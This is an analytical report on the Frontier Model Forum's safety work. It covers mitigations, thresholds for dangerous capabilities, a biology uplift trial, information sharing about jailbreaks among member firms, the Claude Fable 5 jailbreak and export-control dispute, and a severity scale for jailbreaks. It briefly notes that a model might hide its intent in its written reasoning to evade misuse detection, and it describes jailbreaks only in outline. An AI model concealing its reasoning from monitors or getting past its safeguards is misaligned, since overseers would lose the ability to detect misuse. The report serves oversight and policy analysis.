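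### Mitigations

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) defines mitigations as protective measures on frontier models that aim to reduce the risk of very severe harms. It covers five types:

| Type | Example | Limit or trade-off that the Forum reports |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Removing dangerous material from the training data | Much of the same material is useful for medicine or defense |
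| Behavioral alignment | Training a model to refuse dangerous requests | Whether this works reliably is an open question |
| Detection and intervention | Scanning requests and answers for signs of misuse | A model might learn to hide its intent in its written reasoning |
| Access control | Giving some abilities only to verified users | Identity checks can conflict with privacy |
| Supporting ecosystem | Helping others screen orders for synthetic DNA | Sharing details of threats could help attackers |

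In the report, the Forum is fairly candid about weak methods. "Unlearning", for instance, means removing specific knowledge from a model after training, and the Forum warns that a small amount of further training may restore it. Developers therefore combine several measures and should test them individually and together.

The report does not cover a company's organizational security, risk governance or safety culture. The 2024 brief on components used "mitigation" more broadly, to include measures against the theft of a model. Under the narrower scope, a company could have all five types of mitigation in place and a thief could still copy the model and remove its refusals. The Forum covers security in other documents, but a reader who sees that a firm has "implemented frontier mitigations" should check which meaning the firm intends.

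The report also leaves open how much a mitigation has to reduce the risk. Its test is whether the developer judges the remaining risk "acceptable".

### Third-party assessments

The Frontier Model Forum says a third-party assessment can have three functions. In *confirmation*, outsiders check the developer's work by repeating a test, reviewing its design or examining the argument that connects the results to a safety claim. In *robustness*, they use their own methods or try to break the safeguards. In *supplementation*, they lend the developer expertise, for example by designing a biology test that its staff couldn't.

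The Forum defines "third-party assessment" broadly. In supplementation, the outsider is closer to a consultant than an examiner, and the Forum acknowledges that this work is less about evaluating safety claims. One form of robustness testing can involve the company's own employees, provided they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests. A model can therefore undergo a "third-party assessment" without anyone outside the company judging whether it is safe.

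The report does not cover regulatory compliance or broader auditing, so a developer and a regulator could easily misunderstand each other. In one case from the report, a model narrowly stays below a threshold for autonomous AI research. The developer might pay an outside laboratory to repeat the tests in order to avoid a mistake before the launch. A regulator might want the same tests to find out whether it can trust the company. The regulator would care who chose the laboratory, whether the laboratory could publish an unwelcome result, and whether other companies had faced the same test. The developer's contract could fully meet the Forum's description without giving the regulator a copy of the findings.

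The Forum lists access for assessors, ways to pay for them and rules for sharing what they find as topics for further work. It advises giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, which protects trade secrets but can limit what they notice. It planned a follow-up that would match its terms to those in existing testing standards, but its publications page listed no such title as of September 2026.

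### When a description becomes a norm

Eight of the 18 issue briefs have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles. The technical reports have plainer titles but use more cautious verbs. In 2024 the Forum wrote "we recommend" and "should", while the 2025 reports mostly describe what developers "may" do. The report on third-party assessments describes "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards", and adds that no such standards exist.

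The caution is partly justified. Tests for AI models go out of date quickly, and a fixed list of benchmarks from 2024 would be of little use now. But a company can't violate guidance that says only what it "may" do, and documents labeled "preliminary" tend to stay that way. The publications page lists no final version of any of the three preliminary taxonomies, the oldest of which are almost two years old.

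A description of what firms do can become a norm without any change in its wording. If no official standard exists, a new developer that wants to behave responsibly will look at what the leading firms do, and the Forum's account is the obvious source. The Forum encourages developers to use its documents this way. It offered its framework components as a starting point for firms that want to write their own, introduced its technical reports as support for developing standards, and argued that more uniform practice would set clear expectations for "what constitutes adequate safety and security practices".

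The difference between describing a practice and recommending it matters most when the practice is lenient. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may go ahead with some limited deployments while their evaluations are still running, if early results indicate minimal risk. This is useful and probably accurate as a description, but as a norm it would mean that a responsible company can give some users a model before it has finished testing it. Anyone proposing that norm should have to argue for it, but the Forum doesn't need to, because its report only describes what companies do.

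Twelve developers, including all six Forum members, had published frameworks by April 2025. The Forum's guidance may not be the reason, since the Seoul commitments came before it and many of the same companies had signed them.

### Changes of name

The Forum called the policies "safety frameworks" in its brief of November 2024 and "frontier AI safety frameworks" in the title of its report series the following April. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) was the first publication on the Forum's list with "frontier AI frameworks" in its title. The website menu changed later, from a workstream on "Safety Frameworks" in June 2025 to one on "Frontier Frameworks" by March 2026.

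The Forum applied the change unevenly. The introduction to the report series used both names in April 2025, and the web version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* kept the old series title after the PDF dropped it. In its annual report, the Forum removed "Safety" from the titles of two older briefs, on components and thresholds. Its publications page still has the original titles, so anyone searching for these briefs should try both versions.

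The description of the Forum's purpose changed too. In October 2023 the founders wrote of "safe and responsible development" in a joint announcement, which OpenAI published as *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). In August 2026 the heading on the Forum's homepage was *Advancing frontier AI safety and security*. "Security" can mean protecting a model from thieves or protecting a country from attack, and the Forum works on both. Its publications list has no notice of either change in wording. The idea of a framework stayed much the same throughout.

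### The AI Safety Fund

Research grants are the part of the Forum's work in which outsiders do most of the writing. The grants come from the AI Safety Fund, which the founders announced in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The Forum now describes it as a $12 million initiative. The money came from the four founders and four philanthropic supporters: Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype), Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The annual report does not list how much each gave.

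| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Started April 2024 | Awarded November 2025 |
| Recipients | 12 | 11 |
| Total | $4 million | More than $5.2 million |
| Subjects | Biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities, deceptive behavior | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents, synthetic content |

The two rounds add up to a little over $9.2 million. The director's letter in the annual report puts the total at more than $10 million, with no explanation for the difference. Most of the money has been spent, and the Forum plans to use the rest for narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in safety research.

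One grantee, Nemesys Insights, developed about 1,000 prompts for testing whether a model could help with a bacterial attack. Another, the biosecurity organization SecureBio, produced the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virus research and include original photographs and microscope images. The test is available to company safety teams, regulators and academics. It is a better candidate for a boundary object than most of the Forum's definitions, because a company can use it to decide on safeguards and an agency can use it to check the company's claims.

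The process for choosing AI Safety Fund grantees has become less independent. When the first round began, the Meridian Institute ran the fund through Meridian Prime, which the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described as the fund's "independent administrator". Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. According to its *AI Safety Fund* page, the Forum has managed the fund directly since then.

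The second round therefore came from an organization whose board consists entirely of employees of AI companies. It chose the projects from over 100 proposals through "a rigorous review process", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Neither that description nor the annual report identifies who chose them. They may well have been independent scientists, and nothing suggests that they favored easy tests. But the grants help determine which dangers researchers learn to measure, and the companies whose models will be measured now control the organization that awards them.

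## How does the Forum define the point at which a model needs stronger safeguards?

The Forum has written about two ways of deciding that a model needs closer attention. A developer can measure the computation used to train the model or test what the model can do. The Forum prefers testing abilities, but it started with computation in May 2024 because policymakers were already proposing rules based on it.

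### Measuring training compute

Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP. For many language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: two to predict the next token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

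Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. This model is well above the EU threshold and well below the states', so it would give its developer extra duties in the EU but not in either state.

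The formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* describes the same general approach, calculating the total from the model's design, but doesn't include the formula. The Forum also accepts a cruder method, in which the developer multiplies the number of days its chips ran by their peak speed. Because chips rarely reach that speed, the Commission also multiplies by the share of it they achieve, which is 50% in one example. Leaving out this step would double the estimate for that model. An overestimate does little harm in a first screening, which is one of the uses the Forum suggests for the method.

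The two bodies agree on some counting rules, but the Forum's brief is silent on several others:

| What to do with... | Forum, 2024 | European Commission, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-precision operations | Count them like any others | Count them like any others |
| Calculations repeated to save memory | Leave out | Leave out |
| Abandoned versions and failed experiments | Leave out abandoned versions | Leave out work that only taught the researchers something |
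| Fine-tuning after the main training | No explicit rule | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | No explicit rule | Count, including samples the developer threw away |
| Training a larger model that then teaches this one | No explicit rule | Leave out |
| Errors | Shortcuts may change the total by less than 5% | The estimate may be off by up to 30% |

Whether a law applies can depend on which training compute is counted. Suppose a developer spends 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training, the long initial phase in which a model learns to predict text, and another 2 × 10²⁵ on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. The total of 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP is over the 10²⁶ threshold, but the model falls under it if only pre-training counts.

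California's law requires developers to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning when they count training compute. The Forum's brief doesn't list which stages count. It excludes operations that don't improve the final model, so later training presumably counts, but it doesn't explicitly rule out reporting pre-training alone.

This gap mattered less when the EU drafted its AI Act. Pre-training then made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. In the example above, it makes up 81%.

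The Commission also tolerates enough error that a developer could honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, for a model whose true figure was 1.15 × 10²⁵.

Developers often make many versions of one underlying model. In the most generous rule in its brief, the Forum recommends that they report only the best version every six months. This saves a lot of paperwork, but the developer chooses the criteria for "best", so a version that was worse overall but unusually good at virology could go unreported.

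Even with perfect counting, a fixed threshold covers more models as developers use more computation. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research center, recommended using such thresholds to identify only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If both are right, the EU will have to raise its threshold.

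Erben and colleagues also warned that the link between pre-training and ability has weakened, partly because newer models do more of their computing while answering questions. They still considered training compute the best available proxy before a model's release, since a developer can estimate it in advance and outsiders can check it.

### Why the Forum prefers capability thresholds

The Forum considers compute useful at best as an initial filter. Its February 2025 brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, compares compute thresholds with three alternatives. The table applies each kind of threshold to biological weapons, using invented figures for the risk threshold. The weakness given for outcome-based thresholds comes from a later brief.

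| Kind of threshold | Example of a trigger | Main weakness according to the Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Small models can be dangerous and large ones harmless |
| Risk | The model adds a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people | Nobody can estimate such figures reliably yet |
| Capability | The model can give clear instructions for making a lethal, contagious pathogen | It can miss how people will use the model after release |
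| Outcome-based | The model would enable a non-expert to carry out a particular attack | Complete and realistic scenarios are hard to write |

Risk thresholds come closest to what the public cares about, which is the probability and size of the harm. Regulators use them in aviation, where decades of data on how aircraft fail let them set an acceptable rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour. AI developers have no comparable record, and the harm would also depend on things they can't easily model, such as who tries to misuse the system and how well other defenses work.

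The Forum prefers capability thresholds as a compromise between risk thresholds and compute thresholds. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely related to it than compute is. The Forum also says that most frontier AI frameworks already used capability thresholds, so its preference matched company practice.

The argument is good as far as measurement goes. In 2025, nobody could have verified a claim that a chatbot raised the yearly chance of a pandemic by 0.01%. But someone still has to make the political judgment about how much danger to accept, and a risk threshold would at least express that judgment as a number people could argue about.

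### From dangerous abilities to acceptable release

The Frontier Model Forum added more detail in its June 2025 report on risk taxonomy and thresholds. It first said that frameworks should cover severe and credible risks where the model adds to the danger from existing tools and the harm would be fast or hard to reverse. By this test, companies were converging on three areas also covered by the Forum's capability assessments: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behavior. Each member's framework included at least two of them.

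Frameworks then typically use a pair of thresholds in sequence:

1. An *enabling capability threshold* is a capability threshold in the usual sense.
2. An *acceptable development or deployment threshold* determines whether the developer may release the model, or continue training it, once the safeguards are in place.

A model can cross a capability threshold and still be released if the developer judges its safeguards good enough. For example, Anthropic required a "Safeguards Assessment" and Amazon asked whether safeguards "appropriately mitigate" the risks. METR (2025) noted that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. For now each company decides for itself, although the Forum wrote that the final decision on trade-offs between risk and benefit needs public discussion and suitable governance.

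Companies also have to choose what to compare a model with. A static baseline is the set of tools available at a fixed date, such as 2023. A marginal baseline is whatever is available now, including other companies' models.

A marginal baseline can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose that 10 of 100 novices could complete a dangerous task in 2023, and that each new generation of models lets four more succeed. A company adds safeguards only if its model helps at least five more people than existing tools. After five generations, 30 of the 100 succeed, but no model has triggered the safeguards. With a fixed 2023 baseline, the second generation would have triggered them, because it helped eight more people than the 2023 tools.

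If equally dangerous tools are already easy to get, a company that holds back its model to meet a fixed baseline loses business and protects hardly anyone. The Forum also doubted that companies could keep to such a baseline without industry-wide or international rules.

In mid-2025, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon measured the danger of their models against currently available tools, while Anthropic used online resources from 2023 and OpenAI used tools from 2021. Despite their fixed baselines, Anthropic and OpenAI both reserved the right to reconsider, and possibly lower, their safeguards if a competitor released or was about to release a similarly capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI promised to admit publicly if it did so, and both companies promised to remain more careful than the competitor. Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted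 similar ones.

### The core biosafety threshold

The Forum came closest to defining a common threshold in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published on 12 May 2025. It reported "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold, based on the question of whether a model or system can do the following:

| Part of the threshold | The Forum's wording | What it leaves open |
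|---|---|---|
| How much help | "significantly enabling" | How much is significant |
| Who gets it | "human individuals or groups with limited scientific expertise" | Whether a biology student counts |
| What they could do | "obtain, produce, or deploy biological threats" | Whether help with a single step is enough, as "or" suggests |
| Compared with what | "compared to other available resources" | The date, and whether other AI models count |

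The Forum arrived at this wording by comparing its six members' frameworks, and the consensus mainly describes what the companies had already written. The Forum also held discussions with academics and government participants. This gave officials some opportunity to influence the brief, but the Forum didn't report what they said or whether their comments changed anything.

The Forum recommended using the core threshold mainly to decide on further assessments or safeguards. Crossing it does not mean that a novice could make a weapon because, as the Forum pointed out, an attacker would still need a laboratory and dangerous materials.

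The Forum also listed abilities that would be strong evidence that a model had crossed the threshold, if the model were much better at them than other available resources. They include reasoning scientifically about threats at an expert level, helping to get materials and equipment, helping to design or release weapons, and doing biological research independently. A developer should look at several kinds of evidence together, but the Forum said it was still unclear which combination would be enough.

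The vagueness of "significantly" was already a familiar problem. In January 2025, Pistillo had collected criticisms of company frameworks in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, including that reasonable observers could disagree about what OpenAI's earlier phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" meant. He cited a British government recommendation that observers with the same information should be able to agree on whether a model had reached a threshold. The core biosafety threshold fails this test. If a model raised novices' success rate from 10% to 15%, one observer could consider the 50% increase significant, while another could consider five more successes per hundred people too few.

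Pistillo proposed breaking each dangerous ability into the smaller skills it requires, which evaluators could test one by one. The Forum would build a preliminary consensus on a list of these skills, and official standards bodies would then turn it into a standard. The Forum's list of biological abilities is a small step in this direction, but it doesn't specify how well a model must perform on any of them before it needs stronger safeguards.

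In May 2025 the Forum suggested that a consensus on what "significant" means might be useful. As of September 2026, its publications list included no later brief on biosafety thresholds.

### Where the consensus ends

The Forum's appendix lists the members' own thresholds as of May 2025. The table compares the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind thresholds that are closest to the core wording. The companies can revise their thresholds at any time, and Google published a new version of its framework in September 2025.

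| | OpenAI, "High" | Anthropic, "CBRN-3" | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic education in science or technology | A "low-resourced actor" |
| How much help | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "significantly assist" | "significantly assist", with a "substantial increase" in ability to do harm |
| What they could do | Create known biological or chemical threats | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons | Cause a mass casualty event |
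| Compared with what | Tools available in 2021 | Online resources from 2023 | Not stated in the quoted threshold |
| Time and money | Not stated | Funding and up to one year | Few resources |

The three companies' thresholds all address the risk that a model could help people carry out attacks they previously couldn't have. The policies are similar enough that a reader of one would understand the other two.

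Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could still disagree about a particular model. Suppose a model helps a novice obtain a dangerous agent but not produce one. Read literally, Anthropic's threshold covers this, because obtaining a weapon is enough. OpenAI's probably doesn't, because the novice has to be able to create the threat. Google DeepMind's covers it if the help substantially increases the person's ability to cause mass casualties.

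The companies also describe different kinds of attackers. A biologist with a doctorate and little money is a low-resourced actor under Google DeepMind's wording but not a novice under OpenAI's. Anthropic assumes the attacker has funding.

The other members' definitions also vary. Amazon required that a non-expert be able to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, a stricter standard of proof than "obtain, produce, or deploy". Microsoft classed a significant reduction in barriers for low-skilled attackers as "Critical", its top level. OpenAI classes help for novices as "High" and reserves "Critical" for models that could enable experts to develop highly dangerous new threats, or that could complete the work without people. A regulator could easily assume that "High risk" means the same thing at Microsoft and OpenAI.

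The Forum acknowledges that its members fully agree only on the importance of measuring how much a model helps low-skilled actors. They differ more on help for experts. Anthropic had a separate threshold for help to moderately resourced state programs, while Google DeepMind's entry in the appendix lists no comparable threshold.

The core threshold therefore works quite well as a boundary object among companies. Each can agree with the general wording and use a more exact version internally. But a regulator enforcing it would have to settle the questions the general wording leaves open, and would get different answers depending on which company's framework it used.

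### Can anyone measure uplift?

A precise threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a model has reached it. The Forum recommends uplift studies as one source of evidence, and it helped pay for the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory techniques.

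An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks from June to August 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The virus was harmless, and the researchers kept the tasks separate so that nobody carried out a complete real project. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that can block dangerous requests.

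| Result | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed cell culture, regular attendees only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this favorable to AI if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05. By that standard, the trial found no significant benefit on its main measure, and the benefit for cell culture was significant only among people who attended regularly.

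The main result is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because so few people finished that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the internet group. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, reliably detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% would take roughly 350 people in each group.

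Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on average, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. These analyses are more sensitive, and they indicate that a modest benefit is more likely than none. However, the researchers chose the combined analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a test planned in advance.

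None of the thresholds in the Forum's appendix specifies a number, so a company can't tell from a modest benefit whether its model has crossed a threshold and needs stronger safeguards. The trial's best estimate is above the threshold if "significant" means a 30% higher success rate, but below it if "significant" means a doubling. Even then, the margin of error is wide enough to include a doubling.

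The choice of baseline also affects the result. The internet group could use websites from 2025 but not chatbots, which is fairly close to OpenAI's 2021 baseline. A comparison with that group doesn't show what the models added to the AI tools already available in 2025, which is closer to what Microsoft, Meta and Amazon wanted to know.

The trial also showed why companies shouldn't rely only on written tests. The models had been chosen for strong scores on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test that the AI Safety Fund supported. Yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often gave the AI group wrong DNA sequences and reagents, errors a novice may not know enough to notice. An expert might have benefited more from the same answers.

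The Forum's involvement is a reason to read the study carefully. The Forum was one of three funders, Meserole sat on the advisory board that authorized publication, and staff from all six member companies helped with design or operations. However, the funders had no authority over the design, the people assessing the samples didn't know who had used AI, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance and published their analysis code. These are much better safeguards against a biased result than the Forum's own briefs have. The researchers also openly discuss the low completion rates.

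The bigger limitation is the age of the models. The newest were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which participants received in August 2025. Both have been out for more than a year, so under the Forum's membership definition they are among the older models that a new frontier model must outperform. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, and people may have become better at using AI models. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as a worst-case estimate even for the time of the trial.

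The laboratory work took eight weeks, and the paper appeared six months later. A company deciding whether to release a model next month can't wait that long, so it will rely on faster tests of knowledge and individual skills, and on its own judgment of how well those tests predict what a novice could do in a laboratory.

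## What do members tell each other about attacks and incidents, and what do governments learn?

Tests before a release don't catch every weakness, and companies learn a lot about their models from attackers. One company's discovery can help the others, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may also work on a competitor's. The Forum runs a confidential channel through which its members can share such discoveries, but governments are not part of it.

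### The agreement of March 2025

All of the Forum's members signed the agreement behind this channel, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, which appeared on 28 March 2025. The members' experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections. Sharing is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

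| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards), corrupted training data |
| Threats | Attempts to break into a model or manipulate it | Possible attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with CBRN weapons, offensive hacking, acting autonomously |

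The Forum had already tried a simpler approach, helping to notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published its threat reports.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief from May 2026, explains more of the process. If a researcher at one member firm discovers a new jailbreak, the report would travel roughly like this:

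1. The firm checks that the discovery fits one of the three categories and decides whether to share it. It can choose not to.
2. It passes the details to other members under the Forum's legal and technical arrangements, which the Forum says protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.
3. The other firms may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all of them related to safety and security. For instance, they can test their own models against the jailbreak, create training data to fix the weakness, or improve the systems that watch for attacks.

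The permitted uses do not include advertising that a competitor's model is easier to break. This restriction matters because a firm that reports a flaw in its own model reveals it to rivals.

The Forum's public accounts give no deadline for sharing. They also don't specify whether every member receives every report, whether the recipients learn which firm sent it, or whether the Forum's staff read it.

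Members' safety and business reasons for sharing information can be hard to separate. In adversarial distillation, a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's better model. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors*, a fairly weak secondary source, estimates that the copy can reach 80% to 90% of the original's performance with much less computing power. A copy without the original's safeguards could be dangerous, but even a safe copy would take customers from the original developer. Members therefore have a commercial reason to warn each other about distillation, which they don't have for, say, a model's knowledge of viruses.

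### What the Forum has disclosed about the first year

The Forum's *Progress Update*, published on 16 February 2026, reported that members had shared information including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer.

The update contains no counts of the reports members sent, the firms that sent them, or the flaws that recipients fixed as a result. In May the Forum again described the first year as promising and mentioned "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" without giving an example. These statements could describe a channel that carried hundreds of reports or only a handful.

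The need for secrecy explains some of this. Attackers can use a published jailbreak, and with only six members it might be easy to guess which firm had a particular problem. But the Forum could publish the total number of reports in each category, or the typical time between a warning and a fix, without revealing much.

The most specific result in the update concerns dual-use prompts, which are requests that could come from an attacker as well as from a legitimate scientist or security worker. The Forum used the agreement to develop test datasets and documents on how models should respond to these prompts. It planned to share more later in 2026, but as of September no title on its publications list mentioned dual-use prompts. The Forum also expects to create tools that are too sensitive to publish. Withholding them is a reasonable precaution, but independent scientists will find some of the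 Forum's guidance harder to judge because they can't inspect the evidence behind it.

In its update, the Forum quoted its founders' original mandate to set up secure ways of sharing information "among companies, governments and relevant stakeholders". It planned to start with other frontier AI companies and build further channels "as needed". In May 2026, nearly three years after the launch, it was still exploring what it could appropriately share with governments. The Forum's standing page on the subject, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists no news later than the May brief.

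### Sharing, reporting and responding

In the May brief, the Forum argued that people often confuse three activities:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | All the time | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who tells whom | Companies, researchers and governments tell each other | Usually a company tells an authority | Depends on the case |
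| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |
| Usual basis | Trust | A law, regulation or agreement | The company's own plans |

Suppose a user gets a company's model to draft part of an attack on a water utility, and the company notices and blocks the account before anything happens. Under the Forum's scheme, sharing information about this near miss would usually be voluntary. If the attack had shut down the utility, the company might also have had to report it to the government. The response includes blocking the account, repairing the safeguard and finding out what went wrong.

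An official who receives a report every time a chatbot gives a suspicious answer will struggle to find the serious cases, and a legal duty to report doesn't by itself provide the staff to act on the reports. The Forum therefore recommended defining reportable incidents precisely, and wanted the companies that would have to report them to help write the definitions.

But near misses would also show officials that a danger was growing. If companies report near misses only through voluntary channels, and the Forum's own channel is closed to governments, officials will learn of them only when a company chooses to brief an agency directly, which the Forum mentions as an option.

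It also warned against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger a duty to report, on the grounds that a company will say less to its peers if each message might create a legal obligation. This is a good argument against making the message the trigger, but a bad one for exempting the incident itself from reporting, because then five competitors might know about a serious danger that the responsible authority hadn't heard of. The brief doesn't ask for such an exemption, but a legislator would have to word the rule carefully to avoid creating one.

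The Forum's advice on deadlines has a similar problem. It objected to deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause, since these lead to hasty and unreliable reports. A law could solve this by requiring a short first notice within days and a full analysis later, but the brief does not discuss this option.

Two days after publishing the brief, the Forum presented its distinctions at a NIST workshop on 14 May. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum's slides for the talk, states that the Forum is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". The talk gave the Forum a chance to influence how officials think about reporting rules, but the slides can't show whether it did. On 4 June, the Forum also presented the sharing mechanism to a House subcommittee as one of its achievements. Eight days later, the government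 took action over a jailbreak it had learned about by other means.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 is an Anthropic model for the general public. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity. The following timeline combines two accounts, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* and a Japanese report, @IT's *公開3日で停止した「Claude Fable 5」が復活 AI脱獄の採点ルールも稼働* (2026):

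- **9 June 2026:** Anthropic released both models. The Commerce Department and CAISI had reportedly tested Fable 5 beforehand and had not told Anthropic to hold it back.
- **Soon afterwards:** Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to reveal flaws in some software code. Amazon told Anthropic, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the matter on a call with administration officials.
- **12 June:** The US government put both models under export controls, so Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and suspended access for everyone.
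- **26 June:** The government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again.
- **30 June:** Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls, and that Fable 5 would return the next day. It claimed that its improved safeguards blocked the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases.

It is still unclear how serious Amazon's discovery was. An independent security expert played it down, and a week after the suspension Transformer wrote that nobody outside knew whether it was severe or even a jailbreak. Defenders also look for flaws in code every day. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and considers the rest low-risk. So the severity depends on how hard the flaws were to find, and the White House had no agreed scale for judging that.

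Amazon and Anthropic had both signed the Forum's agreement, which lists jailbreaks as an example of what members can share. But according to the published accounts, Amazon went to Anthropic directly and Jassy spoke to the administration himself. Those accounts describe no role for the Forum. The government therefore learned of the problem from the head of another company, which also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service.

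About a week into the suspension, Politico reported that Anthropic and the White House were developing common benchmarks for future jailbreaks. According to Transformer's summary, these would cover how far someone had bypassed the safeguards, which capabilities this exposed and what the practical consequences were. Transformer said it was unclear whether CAISI, which has the most AI expertise in the government, was involved.

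When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic also promised to give designated agencies access to important models before release and to tell the government promptly about serious jailbreaks and misuse. It wanted the same rules for every frontier developer. Anthropic's promise gives the US government a more definite claim to information than anything in the Forum's agreement, although only one of the six members has made it.

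### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic published its own draft scale for rating jailbreaks in early July (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). In November the Forum announced version 1.0 of a framework for the whole industry in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The framework covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

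An assessor gives a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware described the two ends of each scale:

| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than what existing tools and models offer | About as capable as the model without any safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for a single action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign |
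| Ease of deployment | Needs a highly skilled person to steer it | Lets a novice run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a lot of money, special access or special infrastructure to find | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the other two likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the rating up or down. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere, how easy it is to use has little effect on the rating. A zero means that a company can deal with the jailbreak under its ordinary policies, not that the jailbreak is harmless.

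One hypothetical technique gets a model both to look for software flaws and to write malware. Someone has posted it online, but an expert has to guide the model throughout. It scores 3 for scope, 0 for deployment and 3 for discovery.

Suppose two assessors disagree about capability gain. One knows of a rival model with weaker safeguards that does the same work equally well, so he gives a 0. The other hasn't heard of that model and finds that the jailbroken model performs as well as it would without safeguards, so she gives a 3. Her scores total 9 out of 12, which makes the jailbreak a serious problem. The first assessor considers it routine, despite its high scores for scope and discovery.

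Smaller disagreements also add up. If one assessor is a single point stricter on every dimension, the totals differ by four points, a third of the scale. A company could then spend its first week fixing the wrong jailbreak, or a government could restrict a model that another assessor would have left unrestricted.

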